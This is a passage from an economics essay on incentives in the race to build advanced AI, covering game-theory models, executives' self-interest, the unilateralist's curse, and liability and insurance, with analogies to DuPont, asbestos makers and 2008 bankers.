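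*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a later version of the draft *The Suicide Region*, contrasts its argument with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals can sustain cooperation if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the firms in their model choose before the race begins, whereas his are already racing and take their rival's acceleration for granted. The distinction is fair, but it means that Tan shows only what a firm will do if its rival is certain to press on, and not whether the rival would.

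The two-firm example can show how much this matters. So far, each firm that went fast added ten percentage points to the risk. Suppose instead that the first firm to go fast adds most or all of the extra risk, so that the risk when both go fast is closer to 15 percent.

| Risk if both go fast | If its rival goes slow, a firm goes fast when | If its rival goes fast, a firm goes fast when |
|---|---|---|
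| 25% | D is below 205 | D is below 205 |
| 17% | D is below 205 | D is below 1,225 |
| 15% | D is below 205 | Always |

If the risk is 15 percent whether or not a firm slows down against a fast rival, Tan's cancellation follows. But if the rival goes slow, the firm still has good reason to go slow too, provided D is above 205.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In the lower two rows, if D is 300, each firm wants to copy its rival. They can settle into going slow together or going fast together, and both prefer going slow together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only as a pair. Each will help if he trusts the other to help, and otherwise will chase a rabbit alone.

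The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is the better description of AI. Suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if neither side builds a superintelligent AI, that winning is worth W, and that an AI causes doom with probability p however many sides are building one. If its rival holds back, a side should build only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means only if

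p < W ÷ (W + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to reach 50 percent before a side prefers to hold back. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold, neither side would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep.

However, a side should build if its rival does, because doom is then equally likely either way. The essay and Tan therefore agree that a firm should build when its rival won't stop, but they disagree about whether the rival can be persuaded to stop.

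The formula also assumes that both sides agree about the risk. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one firm puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The second firm builds regardless, and the first then has no reason to hold back. Polborn similarly concludes that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, so one confident developer may be enough to keep all the worried ones racing.

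Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the hope of an international treaty on AI safety "seems fanciful to me". Askell and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about companies. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- The developers trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
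- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A large D supplies only the last of these. In the two-firm example with D at 180, a firm that goes slow alone drops from 38.5 to −10, but its rival gains only 2.5 by cheating, rising from 38.5 to 41. A modest fine or a small loss of customers would remove that temptation, even if the firms stayed self-interested and the penalty was far smaller than the disaster.

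*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, goes further and argues that racing is not in the interest of the racers themselves, whether companies or powerful countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that if the advocates of racing were right about the payoffs, racing would be the best choice whatever rivals did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But they think those advocates underestimate the danger of a race, which leaves less time for safety research and could make nuclear war more likely. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. Finally, they argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up because it fears a rival may cause that rivalry.

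This last point doesn't fit a model in which the rival races whatever others do. If a rival is racing mainly because it fears being left behind, seeing others slow down could calm it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, therefore recommend that the United States work on AI safety both on its own and with others.

Whether a firm can hold back alone depends less on which game theory label we give the competition than on three facts about the industry: how much the winner takes, how much one firm's caution lowers the total risk, and whether rivals can check that it is being cautious.

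### How much does the winner take?

In the two-firm example, the loser gets nothing. Suppose the firms still share a prize of 100 but the runner-up gets part of it.

| Winner's share | Runner-up's share | Both firms go fast if D is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 205 |
| 75 | 25 | 77.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 1 |

If the runner-up gets 40, going fast gains so little that almost any shared loss makes both firms slow down. Firms also stop racing at a loss once the runner-up gets about 11, because they would then slow down before D reached 150. Tan finds a more extreme version of this effect, in which no prize would be big enough to make a firm deploy AGI just to get ahead if rivals shared its benefits equally. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", under which the winner would have to share its gains.

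Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always a large advantage. A company that enters a market later can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want, and wait until the regulations are clear. Some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead for as long as the market lasts. A company that fell behind for a year could then still catch up, though companies would still have a reason to hurry, particularly when the gap between them is small.

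Tan's race is so desperate because Tan assumes the opposite, that the first AGI will give its owner lasting control over everyone else. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no record to check this against. Competitors' beliefs also matter, because a firm that wrongly thinks second place is worthless will race as hard as one that is right.

### Would rivals fill the gap?

DuPont made its own PFOA after 3M stopped, so 3M's withdrawal did not protect some of DuPont's neighbours. The buyers of Shell's and Ørsted's oil fields also kept pumping. But closing an oil field, unlike selling it, can reduce the total amount of oil produced. Suppose a company withdraws 100 barrels a day from a large market. The price rises, so other producers pump more and drivers use less. If a 1 percent price rise leads producers to supply 0.6 percent more and drivers to buy 0.4 percent less, rivals will replace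 60 of the barrels, and the other 40 will stay in the ground.

These percentages are invented, but rivals would replace all 100 barrels only if drivers ignored the price or if other producers could expand without raising their costs. A production cut by Exxon would therefore have reduced total oil production, though by less than the cut itself. Replacement by rivals usually reduces the benefit of a firm's restraint but seldom eliminates it.

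Unlike the danger from oil, the danger from AI may depend mainly on the most advanced system in existence. If the leading developer stops and the next is six months behind, no more advanced system appears for about six months, and then progress continues at the second developer's pace. This brief delay helps anyone who can use it to make AI safer, but stopping may not help overall if the second developer is less careful.

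Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this. In the main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

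So in Gan's model, rivals only partly offset one company's restraint, but the common rule achieves much more than a lone volunteer. A company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research delays its arrival only from 18 months to about 22, because its total computing power keeps growing.

The 75 percent probability and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations rather than estimates. Lowering the probability to 25 percent changes how much of the extra danger Gan attributes to competition, with the rest coming from each company ignoring the risk that its speed imposes on the others. The comparison between one company slowing down voluntarily and a rule that applies to all of them is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

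Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a company that can credibly commit to going slowly. Its rivals should slow down too, since they have less to fear from it, and everyone may end up better off. Credibility matters because a pledge that the company can withdraw next year gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people react to a rival's caution. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe step or an unsafe one that was 50 percent longer and paid more immediately. Unsafe steps increased the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

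Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They responded more to each other. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe step were almost twice as high if the opponent had just taken one, and a safe step by the opponent made players more likely to switch to safe steps. Players who were behind chose unsafe steps more often than those who were ahead.

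Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to analyse how players reacted to each other, and did so after their original predictions failed. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, unlike the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. The results suggest that both restraint and recklessness can spread, but volunteers playing for small stakes are a poor guide to how a board that has invested billions would behave.

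### Can rivals see each other slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

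*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that can each stop for good at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go. A firm that stops at that limit knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because the first firm to stop would fall too far behind before its rival found out.

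Whether firms stop depends on trust as well as speed of detection. If each firm has little enough trust that its rival is willing to stop, both race until disaster is certain. With a little more trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. At this intermediate level of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection removes this problem because a firm then gains almost nothing by waiting.

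Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but their model concerns a different kind of information from Fudenberg and Koh's. In the Armstrong model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can't respond to what those rivals do next. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and can then stop too. An inspector who confirmed that a company had paused, without revealing how advanced its systems were, might provide the useful information without the dangerous kind.

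*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and danger arises only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Let h be the risk of disaster per unit of time when firms race, g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them.

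| Level of danger | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| h between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| h above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not an all-out race |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up until g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms hold back at much lower levels of danger. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Holding back alone can therefore be in a firm's own interest, but only when the danger to the firm itself is great enough.

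Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, with h at 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would be better off if they both kept pace with safety.

AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so a rival that sees only released products learns of a broken promise late. In the same model, the longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build, and at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to a slower pace only if the delay is short. To shorten it, AI companies would have to let someone see models they have not yet announced, while nuclear utilities can simply send engineers to walk around a competitor's plant.

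## Does it help that the disaster would strike the firm's own leaders?

In the example of two racing firms, neither speeds up if it would lose more than about twice the prize in a disaster. Few companies have that much to lose, but their leaders might also count their own lives. DuPont's executives met in Delaware, far from the water they were contaminating, whereas an AI system that killed everyone would also kill the head of the company that built it.

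### The case for trusting self-preservation

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a guide for donors, likened AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers and to big banks whose failure endangers everyone. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that if AI threatens human survival, its developers bear that risk too, so it is unclear that rational and fully informed developers would want to race. He thought the main danger was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do. A tax on AI development could correct an externality, but ignorance calls for research into AI's likely effects.

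Barnett gave a fuller version in a May 2025 comment on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. Barnett argued that a company cannot push the risk of extinction onto outsiders the way a factory dumps waste into a river, because its founders and employees would die too and its shares would be worthless. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach most people whichever company came first. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses therefore already considers much of what matters to everyone else. Barnett concluded that companies seem to race because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth.

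*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström uses the example to condemn AI companies, but it also shows the appeal of Barnett's argument. Real drivers hardly ever try such a thing, partly because they would die too, and passengers rely on that.

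### One leader and a 1 percent risk

Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to release an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. She values her own life at $10 billion, so her expected loss is 1% × $10 billion, or $100 million. If we value the lives of all eight billion people at only $1 million each, the expected loss to everyone is 1% × $8,000 trillion, or $80 trillion, which is 800,000 times hers.

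She collects her prize, P, only if everyone survives. If the risk is p, a self-interested executive releases the system when

(1 − p) × P > p × $10 billion

| Risk of extinction | Smallest prize that would tempt her | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $101 million | $80 trillion |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | $800 trillion |
| 25% | $3.3 billion | $2,000 trillion |

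These are large sums, but a founder can expect to make more. If she owns 2 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, a release that raises its value by 1 percent earns her $200 million. Caring about her family and friends makes little difference. If she values 100 other lives as highly as her own, a 1 percent risk costs her about $10 billion, which is still one 8,000th of the loss to everyone.

This calculation leaves out the shared benefits, which are the best part of Barnett's argument. Suppose AI would bring each person medical advances worth 0.6 percent of the value of their life. Nobody would accept a 1 percent risk of death for that, including the executive, who would gain about $60 million and lose $100 million. She would make the choice everyone else wanted, even if she cared only about herself. But if she would also make more than about $40 million from her shares, she would release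 the system. Self-preservation protects the public only while leaders' private gains are small compared with the value they put on their own safety.

Gan reaches a similar result in his model of the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

Competition also makes the risk look smaller. If the executive thinks her rivals will create a 1 percent risk anyway, and her own release would raise it to 1.1 percent, the release adds only $10 million to her expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that companies may then race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

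AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that even people who care unusually strongly about humanity's future may take such risks. In one example, a developer thinks his new model, the largest yet, has a 1 percent chance of threatening humanity. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career, so a 1 percent risk to it matters less to him than losing a tenth of his career. He therefore goes ahead if cancelling the project would set his career back by more than that.

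Grace adds that an AI disaster might take decades to arrive, and that people often care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. A leader who expected the disaster in forty years would be in much the same position as a DuPont director in 1984.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth?

Barnett based his argument partly on the work of Charles Jones, a Stanford economist. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger a society should accept when everyone shares the benefits and the risk. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a yearly risk of extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Society should keep running the AI as long as

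yearly risk × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < yearly growth

With a risk of 1 percent, the left side is 1% × 6, or 6 percent. This is less than 10 percent, so society goes ahead. With a risk of 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, and society should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

As people get richer, they value life more highly compared with extra goods, so a society that runs the AI eventually stops. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, satisfaction can never rise above a ceiling. Society then stops after four and a half years, when it has become 57 percent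 richer and accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

A second model has a single risk at the start. The table shows the largest risk that would be worth taking.

| γ | For 10% growth | For unlimited consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then trading one risk of death for another. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find very little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

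The benefits may also arrive later than these models assume. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back growth, while someone who misuses AI may need to break only one weak link, such as the security of the financial system.

In the 2023 model, rich people should be more cautious than everyone else, which supports Barnett. If γ is 2, a person who consumes ten times the average would accept a yearly risk of at most 0.14 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, compared with 1.7 percent for the average person. If γ is 1, however, the rich person's limit is about 1.2 percent. Founders may also be unusually tolerant of risk, and some want power or a place in history, which the model does not include.

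### What would it be worth paying to reduce the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's national output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. In a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, because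 the risk was very small or the spending would achieve too little.

These figures leave out concern for future generations, so Barnett is right that selfish people have good reason to fear extinction. But Jones calculates how much it would be worth everyone paying together. He told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its output, or more than $310 billion a year. The executive who values her life at $10 billion would pay at most $100 million to eliminate a 1 percent risk, which would cover less than three hours of that spending.

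Jones himself does not think self-interest will restrain the companies. He writes of "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs", and told Gilson that their race is a classic prisoner's dilemma. Each lab tells itself that slowing down would change nothing, and that it may be safer than the others. These problems also weaken Barnett's use of the 2023 model, in which a single decision-maker acts for everyone and has no rivals.

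### Do the leaders believe in the danger?

An executive who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent needs a reward only a tenth as large to justify taking it. Häggström argues that AI leaders are aware of the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction that May.

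We can't tell from public statements how strongly a person feels a danger when making decisions. But even people who believe in the danger may keep building the technology. Häggström suggests that they think someone else will build it anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, are too confident of solving the safety problems, or respond to short-term market pressure. Distrust helped create several of the companies. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI.

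The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is an earlier case of people who thought they might be risking everyone's lives, including their own. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They judged, correctly, that this was very unlikely, and tested the bomb in July 1945. A report on the question by three physicists the next year still called further work "highly desirable". Fear for their own lives may have helped persuade the project's physicists to study the problem, but they went ahead with the test before they had removed every doubt.

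Small risks also add up. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If leaders applied that limit to each release separately, 35 releases at the limit would together bring a 51 percent chance of extinction.

### The most optimistic firm moves first

Even if all the leaders want to live and most of them judge the danger correctly, the most optimistic one can still release a system that endangers everyone. Suppose the true risk of releasing a system is 5 percent, and the heads of five companies would each release it only if they thought the risk was below 2 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance of underestimating the risk that badly, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases the system is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

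The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is probably weaker in practice than in the example, because company leaders read much of the same research and so tend to make the same mistakes. Leaders can also correct for it by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. And if the system were safe, a single optimist would do good by releasing it.

The curse is a serious difficulty for Barnett's argument because it does not depend on a conflict of interest. Even if he is right that companies merely disagree about the facts, that disagreement is enough to produce a reckless release. Better research would help by bringing their estimates closer together, as he suggests, but so would a rule that stopped any one company from acting alone.

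### Could older leaders gain from haste?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ageing, which a superintelligent AI might cure. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A person's age could matter. Suppose AI gives everyone 100 more healthy years if it works and kills everyone if it doesn't. The risk that it kills everyone is 20 percent now but will be 5 percent in ten years. A 35-year-old has a 98 percent chance of living another ten years, and a 75-year-old has a 50 percent chance.

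| | Expected years of life if AI comes now | Expected years of life if AI comes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 35-year-old | 80 | 103 |
| 75-year-old | 80 | 55 |

If two people care only about staying alive, the younger should wait and the older should hurry, so self-preservation can be a reason for haste.

This is probably the least important of the three complications today, because the heads of the leading AI companies are mostly in their forties and fifties. Age also doesn't determine what a person thinks. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström gives his age as 58 but calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

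### The bankers of 2008

Lenders faced a milder version of the same test before the financial crisis, because bad mortgages could cost them their own money. Banks kept many risky mortgage investments on their own books, and their chief executives owned large numbers of their shares. Alan Greenspan admitted he had been wrong to rely on this self-interest. He told Congress that people who had trusted it, himself especially, were in "a state of shocked disbelief".

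Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined nearly 100 large US banks. In 2006 the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found some evidence that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to the shareholders', and no evidence that they did better, as they should have if having more to lose made executives careful. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis and lost a great deal of money, which suggests that they did not foresee it.

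Personal danger could have an effect despite their result. Shareholders' losses are limited, so an executive who shares their interests may still want to gamble with money the bank has borrowed, but an executive who could die has no such protection.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers came out ahead even though both investment banks collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008 they took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman through bonuses and share sales, much more than their shares had been worth at the start. Bhagat and Bolton (2014), in *Financial Crisis and Bank Executive Incentive Compensation*, looked at 14 of the largest US financial institutions and also concluded that pay had encouraged excessive risk.

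AI leaders could not keep their money after human extinction, so those who expect it have a stronger reason to be careful than the bankers had. But that reason does not help if they misjudge the danger. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how middle managers who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. Managers who foresaw a crash should have sold or delayed buying. On average, the managers studied did neither, and some groups bought more property, so many of them probably did not expect a crash. The study does not show what their chief executives believed.

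At least one chief executive saw some of the danger. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would become complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers. He resigned four months later as Citigroup's losses on mortgages mounted.

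## Can the threat of being sued restrain a firm?

If fear for their own lives is too weak to restrain company leaders, courts might restrain them better by making their companies pay for the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as potentially one of the strongest incentives because it gives a company a financial reason to find dangers and build protections before a release. DuPont's case showed how secrecy and long delays weaken that incentive. After a catastrophe, the company may also be unable to pay.

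### When the damage exceeds what the firm is worth

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a recent example from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, in which someone uses a model made by Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

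Suppose the chance of such an attack is 2 percent, and a precaution would lower it to 1 percent.

| | Loss if the attack happens | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $5,000 billion | $50 billion |
| Company | $800 billion | $8 billion |

If the precaution costs $20 billion, the company should refuse it even though society should want it. A company worth twice as much would gain only $16 billion from the precaution, so it would refuse too. The company would also pay nothing for a safeguard that limited the damage to $1 trillion, because it would still lose everything.

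Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harms. Baker thinks this understates their incentive, and tries to measure the gap. In his example, a $5 trillion event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and the company fails once it owes $400 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, of which the company bears $40 million. He assumes that roughly every $20 million spent on safety cuts the risk tenfold, so the first money spent achieves the most.

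| | Best spending on safety | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| For the company | $13.3 million | 1 in 46,000 |
| For society | $35.2 million | 1 in 575,000 |

The company bears 8 percent of the harm but spends 38 percent of the right amount on precautions, because the cheapest ones are worth buying even for a firm that ignores most of the damage. This result depends on some precautions being cheap. A company whose only safeguard was expensive might buy nothing.

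The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the precaution in the first example costs $12 billion. Under strict liability, it saves the company only $8 billion on average, so the company skips it. Under negligence, the company buys it, because a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, while one that skips it faces a 2 percent chance of losing $800 billion, or $16 billion on average. If the precaution cost $20 billion, the company would skip it under either rule.

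This advantage exists only if a court knows about the precaution and decides that a reasonable company would have taken it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing, which makes it hard to verify their safety claims or establish appropriate liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, prefers negligence for general-purpose AI models because the rule is flexible and accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

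Liability also has to outweigh the rewards of winning a race. In the example used earlier to explain the model by Tan, the prize was 100, deployment cost 10, and the AI was safe with 80 percent probability. A firm gained 70 by moving first, however bad the shared disaster would be. A penalty P that falls only on the firm that caused the disaster changes the gain to

70 − 0.2P

The firm stops racing once the penalty, P, exceeds 350, or 3.5 times the prize. If the AI is safe with 98 percent probability, the gain from racing is 88 − 0.02P, so the penalty has to exceed 4,400, or 44 times the prize. The penalty must be larger when disaster is less likely, and hardly any firm could pay 44 times the prize.

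### What asbestos victims received

Johns-Manville was the largest American maker of asbestos products, such as pipe insulation. Breathing asbestos dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancers that usually appear decades later.

Johns-Manville knew about asbestosis by the early 1930s. In 1933 it settled 11 workers' claims after their lawyer promised not to bring any more. Two years later Sumner Simpson, the president of another asbestos company, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The lawyer agreed. In 1949 Johns-Manville's medical director advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early damage as long as they could still work.

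Compensation laws generally prevented these workers from suing their own employer. The suits that eventually threatened the company came from insulators who had handled its products elsewhere. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for one of them, Clarence Borel, against several manufacturers that had failed to warn him. Simpson's letters became public a few years later, and juries began to punish the companies.

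By August 1982, about 16,500 suits were pending against Johns-Manville. The company estimated the eventual cost at about $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth of $1.1 billion. It filed for bankruptcy while it could still pay its everyday bills, and the filing halted the suits.

A trust for the victims opened in 1988 and owned most of the reorganized company's shares, but it ran short of cash within two years. From 1995 it paid 10 percent of the value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut the rate to 5 percent. A person with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, then received $17,500 for a claim the trust valued at $350,000. The business survived, and Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001 for about $2 billion, most of which went to the trust.

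The lawsuits cost the shareholders of 1982 most of their stake, but these were a later generation of owners. Inability to pay is a better explanation for the victims' low compensation than for the managers' conduct in the 1930s, when they had little reason to expect that they would ever face claims for the full harm. American asbestos use fell steeply after 1973, once the suits became a serious threat, but regulators were also tightening dust limits in those years, so the decline cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

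### Moving the liability elsewhere

Johns-Manville became judgment-proof because the claims grew. A company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous business in a separate firm with few assets. If the $800 billion company moved its riskiest product into a subsidiary worth $50 billion, and courts respected the separation, the precaution would be worth $0.5 billion to the company instead of $8 billion.

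DuPont's separation from Chemours in 2015 had some of these features. Chemours took on the liabilities for PFOA and paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion. In 2019 Chemours sued, alleging that DuPont had vastly underestimated those liabilities. DuPont had estimated its maximum realistic exposure to the Ohio Valley injury claims at $128 million, but they settled for about $670 million in 2017. DuPont denied wrongdoing. In 2021 the two companies and Corteva agreed to share up to $4 billion of such costs, with Chemours paying half. The spin-off therefore relieved DuPont's shareholders of only part of the cost. It came three decades after the 1984 decision on emissions, so it can't explain that decision.

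Two statistical studies suggest that such arrangements are common enough to matter. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared the growth in the number of small firms across American industries between 1967 and 1980, judging each industry's hazard by its workers' exposure to carcinogens. The number of small firms had grown faster in the hazardous industries, and Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20 percent. They did not measure injuries. Their estimate is also a large effect to infer from a comparison between industries, since large companies may hand dangerous work to small ones for other reasons, such as lower wages or laxer inspections.

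Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) tested whether plants pollute more when their parent companies are protected from liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. Some regional courts had already taken this view, so the ruling gave parents new protection only in the rest of the country. Akey and Appel compared the change in toxic emissions at subsidiaries' plants in the two areas, and found that emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents gained protection. Those plants had not produced more, but had apparently invested less in equipment to reduce pollution.

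Firms polluted more after a ruling reduced their liability, which is some of the clearest evidence that the threat of liability restrains them. The effect was modest, but the ruling removed only one source of liability, and parent companies could still lose the money they had invested in their subsidiaries.

### Could insurance fill the gap?

One remedy is to require companies to insure against the damage they could cause. An insurer covering the full $5 trillion would charge at least $100 billion for a 2 percent risk, and could halve the price if the company took the precaution. The company would then be willing to spend $20 billion on the precaution, because it would save at least $50 billion on insurance.

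No insurer could pay $5 trillion. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the most that the company and its insurer could lose together would rise from $800 billion to $900 billion, and the value of the precaution to them would rise from $8 billion to $9 billion. Compulsory insurance works well for a small firm that might do medium-sized damage, such as a haulier carrying chemicals, but badly for a huge firm that might do far more.

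An outsider with money at stake may still help by looking for danger. In 1918 a statistician at the insurer Prudential noted that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. The insurers had seen the danger, but asbestos companies could keep operating because no law required them to have insurance.

Insurers know much less about AI. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), many insurers doubt they can cover large losses, because they have little reliable data and fear very high costs. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead of buying insurance. Such a fund guarantees victims some payment but does not increase the total a company can lose, because the company could already have lost that money in a lawsuit.

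Existing cyber and general business policies cover many AI risks, but EconoFact notes that some insurers are trying to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A business that buys AI services may therefore have to bear losses it expected its insurer to cover, which gives it a reason to choose safer products but does nothing for strangers whom the product might injure.

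### Sharing the bill, as nuclear companies do

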